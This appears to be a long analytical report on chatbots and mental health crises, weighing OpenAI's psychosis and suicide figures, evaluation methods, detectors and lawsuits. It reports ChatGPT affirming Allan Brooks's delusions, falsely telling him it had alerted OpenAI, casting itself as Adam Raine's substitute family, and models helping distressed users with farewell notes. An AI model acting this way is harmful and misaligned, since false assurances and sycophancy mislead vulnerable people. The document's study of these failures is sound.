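- 19 had no previous psychosis but had a major risk factor, such as using drugs that can induce it.
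- 16 had no known risk factor and had picked up strange ideas, but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.

The last group contains six of the 60, so Alexander's strict estimate is one case per 100,000 people a year. An estimate based on so few cases could easily be off by a factor of two. It also excludes everyone with a risk factor, the people a chatbot seems most likely to push into psychosis. If all 19 people in the second group also became psychotic, including them would raise the rate to roughly one in 24,000.

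Some of the cases may also have happened more than a year before the survey, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the cases were spread evenly over two years, the yearly rates would be half as high.

Alexander offers his number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, made when no one else had attempted one. The survey is good enough for that purpose, and its result can be roughly reconciled with OpenAI's figure. One in 10,000 people a year, applied to 800 million users, is 80,000 new cases a year. If the signs last about eight weeks, around 12,000 people would show them in any given week, or 2% of OpenAI's 560,000. If friends notice only one case in ten, the share rises to about 22%.

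Both results suggest that most of the people in OpenAI's estimate didn't become psychotic because of a chatbot. But the calculation combines two uncertain estimates with a guess about duration. Alexander's rate covers everyone his readers know, including people who don't use chatbots, so the rate among users must be somewhat higher.

| Count | Method | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated analysis of a sample of conversations | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, from any cause | 0.07%, or 560,000 |
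| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | Survey of blog readers | New cases per person per year that seem linked to AI | 1 in 10,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | The same survey | New cases of full psychosis per person per year, with no known risk factor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Reporting | Known crises during conversations with ChatGPT | Nearly 50 |

The rows differ so much because they count different groups of people. Reporters find people whose crisis was severe and who have someone willing to talk about it. The survey includes people whose friends noticed, and OpenAI's estimate includes people who typed something worrying, whether or not anyone else knows.

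### Why the October figures can't show cause

The October estimates cover a single period, and there are no earlier figures from the same method. OpenAI made them after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they don't cover the months when GG and HH were in use. If the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania had been 0.14% in May 2025, a fall to 0.07% would suggest that the older model had been making things worse. If the share had been 0.07% all along, it would seem more likely that these users were already ill before they used ChatGPT. Neither result would be proof, because the user base also changed over the summer, but either would be much more informative than the October figure alone.

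As Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress that spring, so it has no count from the time. It could still produce one by running its current detector on the conversations it has kept from those months. Users will have deleted some conversations, and people may be especially likely to delete ones that embarrass them after they recover, so the count would probably be a little low.

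The figures also lack a comparison group. To find out how ChatGPT affects people, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or who use a different version. Comparing heavy users with light users would have the same problem as the MIT trial, because loneliness or lack of sleep could lead to both heavy use and psychosis. Researchers would have to know how ill people were before they started using ChatGPT.

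A well-designed experiment can avoid this problem for milder effects. Platformer describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real or hypothetical situations with chatbots, some modified to remove the tendency to agree. People who received sycophantic answers felt more justified in their behaviour and were less willing to make up after an argument. Nobody could ethically run the same experiment to see which chatbot makes more people psychotic. Researchers would have to rely on staggered releases, like the A/B test of HH, or follow a large group of people at known risk.

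OpenAI hasn't reported what happened to the people it counted. Some may have recovered quickly, and some may have been hospitalized. A stable weekly total can also hide large effects in both directions. If ChatGPT pushed 30,000 people into a crisis and helped 30,000 others out of one, the total would be the same as if it had done nothing. It's plausible that ChatGPT helps some people, since Nagata told the BBC that AI can broaden access to mental health support.

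### Existing illness doesn't settle the question

ChatGPT can contribute to a crisis even in someone with an earlier diagnosis, because an existing illness can get worse. In Alexander's survey, 38 of the 60 people, almost two-thirds, had either a previous psychotic illness or a major risk factor. A defender of chatbots could fairly cite that share, but the 38 would include someone whose bipolar disorder had been under control for years and who relapsed after talking to ChatGPT through several nights, even if the conversations set off the relapse.

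Alexander uses bipolar disorder to explain how this could happen. Most people who miss a night's sleep are more tired the next day, but in some people with the disorder, lost sleep leads to mania, which further reduces sleep. He suggests that delusions may work the same way in certain people. A chatbot agrees with an odd idea, the person becomes excited and stops sleeping, their thinking gets worse, and they bring the chatbot a stranger idea. It then makes little sense to ask whether the illness or the chatbot caused the episode, because each increased the other's effect.

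Alexander also compares heavy chatbot use to folie à deux, a rare condition in which a person who lives with someone psychotic, and sees hardly anyone else, comes to share their delusion. Separating the two usually cures the second person. He thinks the chatbot user probably suggests the idea first and gets it back slightly stronger each time. If he is right, some people who seem psychotic should improve quickly once they stop using the chatbot, and a study that followed users could test this. The comparison is only a theory, and Alexander calls the post an exploration of possible analogies.

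A milder example shows how little a conversation reveals about what caused a belief. One of Alexander's relatives, who is retired, happily married and shows no sign of mental illness, has a theory that patches Darwinism with ideas from quantum mechanics. After years away from it, he has taken it up again, apparently with a chatbot's help. Someone who read only those conversations might conclude that the chatbot had given him the idea, but Alexander knows that the theory came first and that the chatbot only made it easier to research and write about.

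Psychiatrists generally don't count a belief as a delusion if many people in the person's culture share it. Alexander imagines social media leading 1,000 people to believe the same strange thing, and chatbots leading 1,000 people each to believe a different one. By the usual rule, only the second group is deluded, even if its members function just as well. The 16 people in his survey who had merely picked up odd ideas are on the border between odd beliefs and delusions. OpenAI's taxonomy includes milder signs such as isolated delusions, but the published 0.07% covers only possible emergencies, so it probably wouldn't include most of these 16.

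### The call for more data

Steven Adler, who led safety-related research projects and products at OpenAI until late 2024, was asking AI companies to disclose more about these problems before the October post. He wrote in his newsletter that he had gone through over a million words of one person's psychotic episode and that ChatGPT had been behaving worse than most people probably thought. The New York Times published an opinion article by him the day after OpenAI released its figures.

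Adler had also warned, in a passage that Raicu quotes, that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good, so their disclosures are a biased sample. The October post partly supports this. OpenAI gave before-and-after figures showing that the quality of ChatGPT's replies had improved, and put the improvement in the subtitle, but it gave no earlier figure for the number of users in crisis.

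OpenAI must have known that 0.07% and 0.15% would produce bad headlines, but it published them anyway, and the critics cite no rule that required it to. Feldman gave the company credit for sharing the statistics. But a company that can choose when to publish will be tempted to wait for a good quarter, and readers can't tell a real improvement from a favorable choice of dates. Publishing the same measure on a schedule fixed in advance would solve this.

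In its answer to the BBC, OpenAI accepted that many people were affected and said it was taking changes seriously, but it didn't commit to further counts. The company promised to test future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, but those tests score the model's replies and don't count users in crisis.

### The first report on teenagers

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes early progress with ChatGPT for Teens, the version that accounts get by default if OpenAI identifies the user as under 18. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, the company reported that:

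- teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average;
- less than 2% of them talk to it for more than three hours without a break;
- in nearly half of the conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

None of these can be compared with the October 2025 estimates, because time spent isn't a sign of psychosis or suicidal planning. But they are relevant to the link between heavy use and distress that the MIT trial found.

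The average is the least useful of the three, because the worry is about a small number of very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average, which could still be under 15 minutes. The share with very long sessions is more helpful, but Reuters doesn't say whether it refers to a day, a month or any time since the teen version launched in August. It also doesn't give the number of teenage users. If there were 50 million, 2% would be a million people.

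OpenAI cited the response to break reminders as a sign that its measures were working. They may be, but many conversations end within any given five minutes, especially after someone has been typing for hours. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group of long conversations and comparing how many in each group end within five minutes.

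## Whether the model's replies to people in crisis improved

Alongside its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI claimed that the October 3 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had cut non-compliant responses by 65% to 80%. A response is non-compliant if it doesn't fully match the behaviour specified in OpenAI's taxonomy, so the term can cover anything from encouraging a delusion to giving a kind but incomplete answer.

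The replies probably improved, but it is far less clear by how much, because OpenAI measured the change in three ways and got quite different numbers from each.

### Three measurements of one update

The 65% to 80% range comes from OpenAI's estimates of how often the model's replies fell short in live traffic, comparing the new version with the GPT-5 released on August 15. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the decrease to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so some of it may come from measures such as sending sensitive messages to a different model.

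For the second measurement, psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies in difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800" replies, so the sample sizes seem to count replies rather than conversations or clinicians.

The third measurement was an automated test with more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area. OpenAI reported that the share of replies that passed rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. The table shows these as failure rates so that readers can compare all three measurements.

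| Area | Fall in live traffic | Fall in clinicians' ratings | Automated failure rate | Fall in automated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 73% to 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 23% to 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 3% | 94% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every area. Their figures are also imprecise. If each model wrote half of the 677 mental health replies and GPT-4o failed 40% of the time, the true fall in the failure rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, given sampling error alone.

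OpenAI gives failure rates only for the automated test. For live traffic, it reports a 65% drop in non-compliant replies without giving the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

### Why the numbers disagree

The different baselines make the results harder to reconcile. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as safer than GPT-4o. If it was, clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o should have seen the largest fall, but they found a fall of 39%. For example, if GPT-4o failed 40% of the time and the August GPT-5 failed 30%, a further 65% fall would bring the October model's failure rate to 10.5%, which is 74% below GPT-4o's.

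The different baselines could explain the gap between the clinicians' results and the automated test's only if GPT-4o had been much better than the GPT-5 that replaced it. The October model failed the automated mental health test 8% of the time. If that were 39% below GPT-4o's rate, matching the clinicians' finding, GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the time, compared with 73% for the August GPT-5. This is hard to believe, so the clinicians and the automated test must have been measuring different things.

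One difference is in the prompts. OpenAI says it deliberately chose conversations likely to draw out bad replies, and according to its system card addendum, it built its tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong. Such a test is useful for spotting progress, but it also exaggerates the next model's improvement. For example, if two models each fail on 10% of all prompts and their failures are unrelated, a test built from the first model's failures would give the first model a score of 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good overall.

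*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, replayed real conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and had various models write new replies. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, it behaved much better than it had the first time. They expected this because they had picked the conversations for being harmful. They add that the original chats may also have involved memory or system prompts that the replay lacked.

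The addendum offers some indirect evidence that selection mattered for OpenAI too. Scores on the 11 tests that existed before the update changed by between −0.8 and +12.5 percentage points, while scores on the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, rose by 65 and 47 points. OpenAI had also trained the model specifically to improve in these two areas, so part of the increase is surely real.

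The graders also differ. OpenAI used its taxonomies to teach the model how to respond and to score the results, so the automated test partly measures how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. Clinicians can dislike a reply that follows those rules. OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers ChatGPT to people ends by asking why talking to it feels easier. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, criticizes chatbots for ending emotional conversations with this kind of question because it encourages the user to keep talking.

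Clinicians also disagree with each other, and this alone would make an improvement look smaller. OpenAI reports that clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies. If every reply has a correct rating and each clinician gets 15% of them wrong at random, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, if the true share of bad replies fell from 50% to 10%, an 80% reduction, the clinicians' ratings would show a fall from 50% to 22%, a 56% reduction.

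As guides to ordinary use, the clinicians' figures may be too low and the automated ones are probably too high. The live-traffic figures avoid the problem of hand-picked prompts, but they leave out bad replies in conversations that OpenAI's system didn't recognize as sensitive. A drop of about half in bad replies is a more cautious overall estimate than 65% to 80%.

### What a 9% failure rate means

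The 91% score is based on replies to conversations that OpenAI selected because models tend to fail on them, and the company warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic. The score therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users, which would be 108,000 of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate.

The true share of users who received a bad reply could still be 9% or higher, because one person may receive many replies. If the model failed on 1% of replies and the failures were independent, someone who received 20 replies during a crisis would have an 18% chance of getting at least one bad one.

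Press reports also changed what counts as a failure. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a 65% to 80% reduction in "harmful or 'undesired' responses". OpenAI's figure covers every reply that didn't fully comply, and many of those may have been harmless. Harmful replies could therefore have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

OpenAI's two documents don't help much in judging whether the replies improved, because they describe the same scores differently. The blog post describes 92% as the share of replies that comply with the company's "desired behaviors", while the addendum describes the matching score as the share that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. The addendum's standard sounds less demanding, since a dull, evasive answer to a frightened person might contain nothing disallowed and still be far from what OpenAI wants.

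### Checking the blog post against the addendum

The figures for two of the three areas match after rounding. The addendum gives the mental health scores as 0.273 and 0.926, and the emotional reliance scores as 0.507 and 0.976. OpenAI seems to have rounded these down to 27%, 92%, 50% and 97%.

The suicide scores don't match. The addendum has two self-harm tests, one for conversations about intent and one for requests for instructions.

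| Test | August 15 model | October 3 model | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post: suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Addendum: self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Addendum: self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The August model scored above 77% on both of the addendum's tests, so combining them can't produce the blog post's figures. Those figures must come from another set of conversations, which the addendum leaves out. The blog post's test shows a larger improvement than either test in the addendum, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

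### What outsiders found in single messages

The most widely reported independent study can't show whether the October update worked, because the researchers tested ChatGPT five weeks before it, on August 28 and 29, 2025. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026. The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send, and matched each with a similar message that contained nothing psychotic. Three versions of ChatGPT each answered all 158 messages once. Clinicians who didn't know which version had written a reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers rounded down to the milder score.

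In one pair of messages, one woman suspects that her husband has been replaced by a clone, and another suspects hers of having an affair. The Washington Times (2026) reported that ChatGPT offered to help the first woman "spot the clues" and gave the second a sympathetic, sensible answer.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio for a worse rating, psychotic against control messages | 95% confidence interval |
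|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |

A second analysis compared the versions directly and estimated the free version's odds ratio at about 26. The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, and the researchers' own wording both misstate this result, because an odds ratio of 26 doesn't mean 26 times as likely. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would imply about 58% for replies to psychotic messages, which is less than 12 times the rate.

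The study is most useful as a check on OpenAI's baseline model. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave inappropriate replies "at the same greatly elevated rate". This slightly overstates the result, since the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a sizeable difference. But the study gives no sign that the August GPT-5 was dramatically worse than GPT-4o, as it would have to be for the different baselines to explain the clinicians' smaller figures.

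The free version's result matters more for public health because most ChatGPT users use that version. Jutla pointed out that ChatGPT had 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers.

Tests of later or smaller models gave mostly encouraging results for direct statements of distress. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 2,046 messages, three times each. Another language model, whose ratings they had checked against experts', rated the replies. GPT-5 nano rarely gave a harmful answer, while GPT-4o mini did so much more often. All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of distress badly. These are cheap models accessed outside ChatGPT, so the comparison is better evidence about the two generations of models than about the October update.

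Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, was especially impressed that it gave advice suited to the person's symptoms instead of just recommending a hotline. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the March study also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. The model still did poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots, which raises doubts about OpenAI's 97% score on emotional reliance. The Times gives no numbers for either comparison.

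### When the danger builds slowly

Vasan's one complaint was that the chatbot couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI had claimed that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of challenging long conversations. But in its full report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, published that November, Common Sense Media wrote that the performance of the four chatbots it tested "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

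OpenAI and Common Sense Media can both be right, because they tested different dangers. A model can keep refusing an explicit request for 50 messages and still miss signs that the user is becoming ill. OpenAI's chart covers long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, which the model can easily recognize but has to keep refusing. The Common Sense Media testers used teen accounts to act out 13 mental health conditions, often revealing the symptoms gradually. In one conversation, a tester described an imagined relationship with a celebrity and showed clear signs of psychosis, including hearing voices. ChatGPT treated it as relationship trouble and suggested calming exercises.

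This report has no scores to compare with OpenAI's 95%, and the testers used teen accounts. But later studies that were more systematic suggest the same. 404 Media describes one in which researchers held a 116-turn conversation based on the delusion that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, and the newer GPT-5.2 did better. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues tested models on 589 conversation histories, and every model encouraged delusions less often than the original chatbots had. However, newer and larger models weren't consistently better, and GPT-5.4 encouraged delusions more often and was less likely to discourage violence when it was given more of the earlier conversation.

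Other researchers have found related problems in shorter conversations. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each conversation lasted about ten turns. The chatbots could strengthen harmful patterns as the conversation went on, according to Becker's Behavioral Health in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

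OpenAI addressed the problem in May 2026. It retrained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, and added safety summaries to carry them into later ones. In its own tests, OpenAI reports these gains in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

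The post doesn't give the scores, but we can work out a limit on the starting score. A score can't exceed 100%, so one that rises by 50% must have started at 67% or lower, or at 50% or lower if OpenAI meant percentage points. Before the update, then, the model had not been giving the safe response in at least a third of these hard cases. That was seven months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, which again shows how much the results depend on the choice of test.

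The May gains also cannot be compared with the October ones, because OpenAI reported the May gains as a rise in safe responses and the October gains as a fall in failures. A 50% rise in safe responses would cut failures by 75% if the safe share rose from 60% to 90%, but by only a third if it rose from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a false note that someone has been suicidal could distort later, unrelated conversations. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

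### Good advice and bad help in the same reply

By August 2026, leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike.

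Most newer models would still carry out requests that should have raised concern, such as helping a visibly distressed user with a farewell note. Often the model expressed concern, suggested getting help and then did what the user had asked in the same reply. This is better than complying without expressing concern, as older models tended to do, but it makes scoring harder because such a reply would pass a test that looks for a hotline number and fail one that looks for dangerous help.

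Chatbots now almost always give a hotline number when someone says plainly that they are suicidal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, and the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of them. Since first replies no longer distinguish one chatbot from another, the researchers tested what came next. Their simulated user turned the help down up to ten times, with lines such as "I'd rather just keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history.

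| OpenAI model | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Raised outside help again after the change of subject | Asked about safety in replies to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |

The first two columns are percentages of conversations and the last is a percentage of replies. In both of OpenAI's model lines, the newer version gave up after about half as many refusals as the older one. Nepal and colleagues found some decline in all five model lines they could compare, which came from three companies.

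GPT-6 isn't necessarily half as safe, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, as the researchers acknowledge. A person who has refused a hotline five times may just stop talking if the chatbot brings it up again. The most persistent model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, kept recommending help almost indefinitely but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, while OpenAI's models nearly always asked. Across the chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked why the person didn't want it, although suicide-prevention training treats this question as a central step.

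The default model's low scores are the most relevant to ordinary users, but the ChatGPT app may do better. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without a system prompt or the other safeguards that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media tested the app itself in 2026 and got much worse results. Its research arm tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and repeated the same prompts after the launch. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts on mental health, schoolwork and other subjects. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical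 service.

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists thought necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms the institute calls Red Lines. Some safeguards still worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The teen version largely stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, but Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that it still invited users to stay in the chat in other ways, even during crises.

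The institute's miss rate of more than a quarter is far higher than the 0.3% of first replies without a referral in Nepal and colleagues' study, most likely because the prompts differed. The simulated users in Nepal and colleagues' study all began by saying that they wanted to die or were thinking about suicide. The institute's prompts covered a range of conditions, so many would have required ChatGPT to recognize a problem that the teenager hadn't named. Failing to recognize such problems was also the main weakness described in the November 2025 report, and a year of updates doesn't seem to have fixed it.

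OpenAI objected that the tests didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work. The institute had sent the company a draft and made some corrections, but it stood by its findings. The study didn't measure how often its raters agreed, which OpenAI had done, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The before-and-after comparison therefore can't show that the teen version made anything worse. The number of missed referrals is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on that comparison. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from industry, including from makers of some of the products it rates.

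ChatGPT's rating for crisis replies did not change, although its overall rating got worse. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, and a year later the institute rated it "Unacceptable", one step worse. But the 2026 rating merged two assessments that had been separate, and the one for mental health support had already been "Unacceptable" in November 2025.

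## What happens when a single conversation is flagged

A detector may be accurate enough to estimate how many users are in crisis but not to decide how to respond to any one of them. If analysts know the detector's average error rates, they can correct the estimate, as in the formula for the October figures, but they can't tell from those rates which conversations it misclassified. A false alarm affects someone who was fine, and a missed case leaves a person in danger without extra help.

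Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 15,000, are at risk of suicide. A detector with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity finds 12,000 of these people and misses 3,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,985,000 users, or 9,985 people. In total it flags 21,985 people, or 0.22% of users. The formula corrects this to exactly 0.15%, but only 55% of the people flagged are at risk, and the formula can't identify which ones.

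The company can make the detector stricter or looser, but reducing false alarms means missing more real cases, and vice versa. The first and last rows use made-up accuracy figures.

| Setting | Recall | Specificity | True flags | False flags | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 99% | 14,250 | 99,850 | 750 |
| Middle | 80% | 99.9% | 12,000 | 9,985 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 50% | 99.99% | 7,500 | About 1,000 | 7,500 |

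The best setting depends on what a flag triggers. A hotline number does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so the loose setting might be acceptable for that. Sending police to the homes of almost 100,000 people who don't need help would do serious harm. A sensible company would use different settings for different actions.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* also reports this figure. According to the complaint, 181 of those messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. His parents say the system never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

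One message with a score of 50% is weak evidence, but 377 flags are much stronger evidence. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, a person who sent 20,000 harmless messages would collect about 20 false flags. The errors may not be independent, since someone writing a novel about suicide could set off the detector every day. But a person who read a few of the highest-scoring messages could probably have distinguished fiction from a real crisis, and the rise in flags over four months was itself a warning.

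The allegation could be true even if, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm that spring. A company can score each message automatically, for example to decide whether to block a reply, without adding up the scores for each user or showing them to anyone.

A self-harm detector would also miss some of what the parents complain about. In one exchange that PolitiFact quotes from court records, ChatGPT told Raine that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see, then added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The chatbot was dangerously setting itself up as a replacement for his family, but there is no mention of suicide in those words.

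OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 court answer. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he had violated the terms of use, including by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. It also argued that his parents had quoted his chats selectively.

The 100 referrals don't fully answer the complaint about the flags. If both sides' numbers are right, ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and kept giving a response that wasn't working. A counsellor whose client ignored the same advice dozens of times would normally try something else or tell someone.

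The parents sued for wrongful death in August 2025. Their amended complaint, filed that October, alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Reduced Suicide Safety Before Teen Died, Parents Say*. Both sides' numbers come from these filings, not from a court's findings.

### Adler's test on the Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the million-word transcript.

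Adler sampled 200 messages from the conversation and ran them through some of the classifiers OpenAI had published with its March study. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on ChatGPT at the time.

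The test shows that OpenAI already had a tool that could detect what was going wrong. The pattern was also obvious. The classifiers labelled ChatGPT's side of the conversation, which OpenAI is responsible for, so nobody needed to diagnose Brooks.

But the test doesn't show that the classifiers would work as an alarm. Adler chose one man's conversation that he knew had gone badly. These results don't include conversations that went well, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate. Someone who spends an afternoon getting ChatGPT to help with a spreadsheet might also get a lot of agreement. If a million people had very long conversations in a week and 2% of the harmless ones passed the same threshold, OpenAI would get about 20,000 false alarms.

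OpenAI could easily find that rate by running the same classifiers on a random sample of long conversations. Adler thinks the company should use such tools in practice and scan for users at risk. He also suggests prompting people to start new chats more often, which would help even when the classifiers fail.

Brooks tried to get the conversation reported. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had alerted OpenAI, and the company confirmed that it had received no report. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but according to Winsome Marketing, he told Fortune that it was "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether he was mistaken. A false assurance like this is worse than none, because a user who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

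### What OpenAI changed

On August 26, 2025, the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI admitted to two weaknesses in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was, so content that should have been blocked got through.

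The Ars Technica article gives a possible technical reason for the first problem. The model compares each new piece of text with every earlier piece, so a conversation ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. This takes more computing power, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would stop following its rules. If the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can process, the model also loses the oldest messages, which may be the ones where the user mentioned suicide.

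The second problem depends partly on thresholds, which OpenAI said it was adjusting so that protections would trigger when they should. This helps with messages that score just below the threshold, but it also causes more false alarms. It helps much less when the classifier scores a message far too low. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and go along with it.

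OpenAI also said in the August post that if it detected a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team would review the conversation and could ban the account or go to the police. The post described no such review for people at risk of suicide. OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

By October 2025, OpenAI was also routing sensitive conversations to other models, and it did this in real time, according to its safety overview (OpenAI, 2025). Routing suits an imperfect detector because a false alarm only gives the user a slower or less familiar reply. But it can't help if the detector misses the conversation, and it doesn't bring in another person.

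OpenAI's May 2026 safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses one only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create summaries, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for personalization. It doesn't say how long that is, or whether users can read the notes and correct a false one.

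The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't cover psychosis or mania, so a case like Brooks's would be left out unless it also involved one of the dangers they do cover. That is a significant omission, because his beliefs grew over three weeks.

### The people who read flagged chats

By April 2026, OpenAI had described its review process in more detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company said that automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff then assess them by looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

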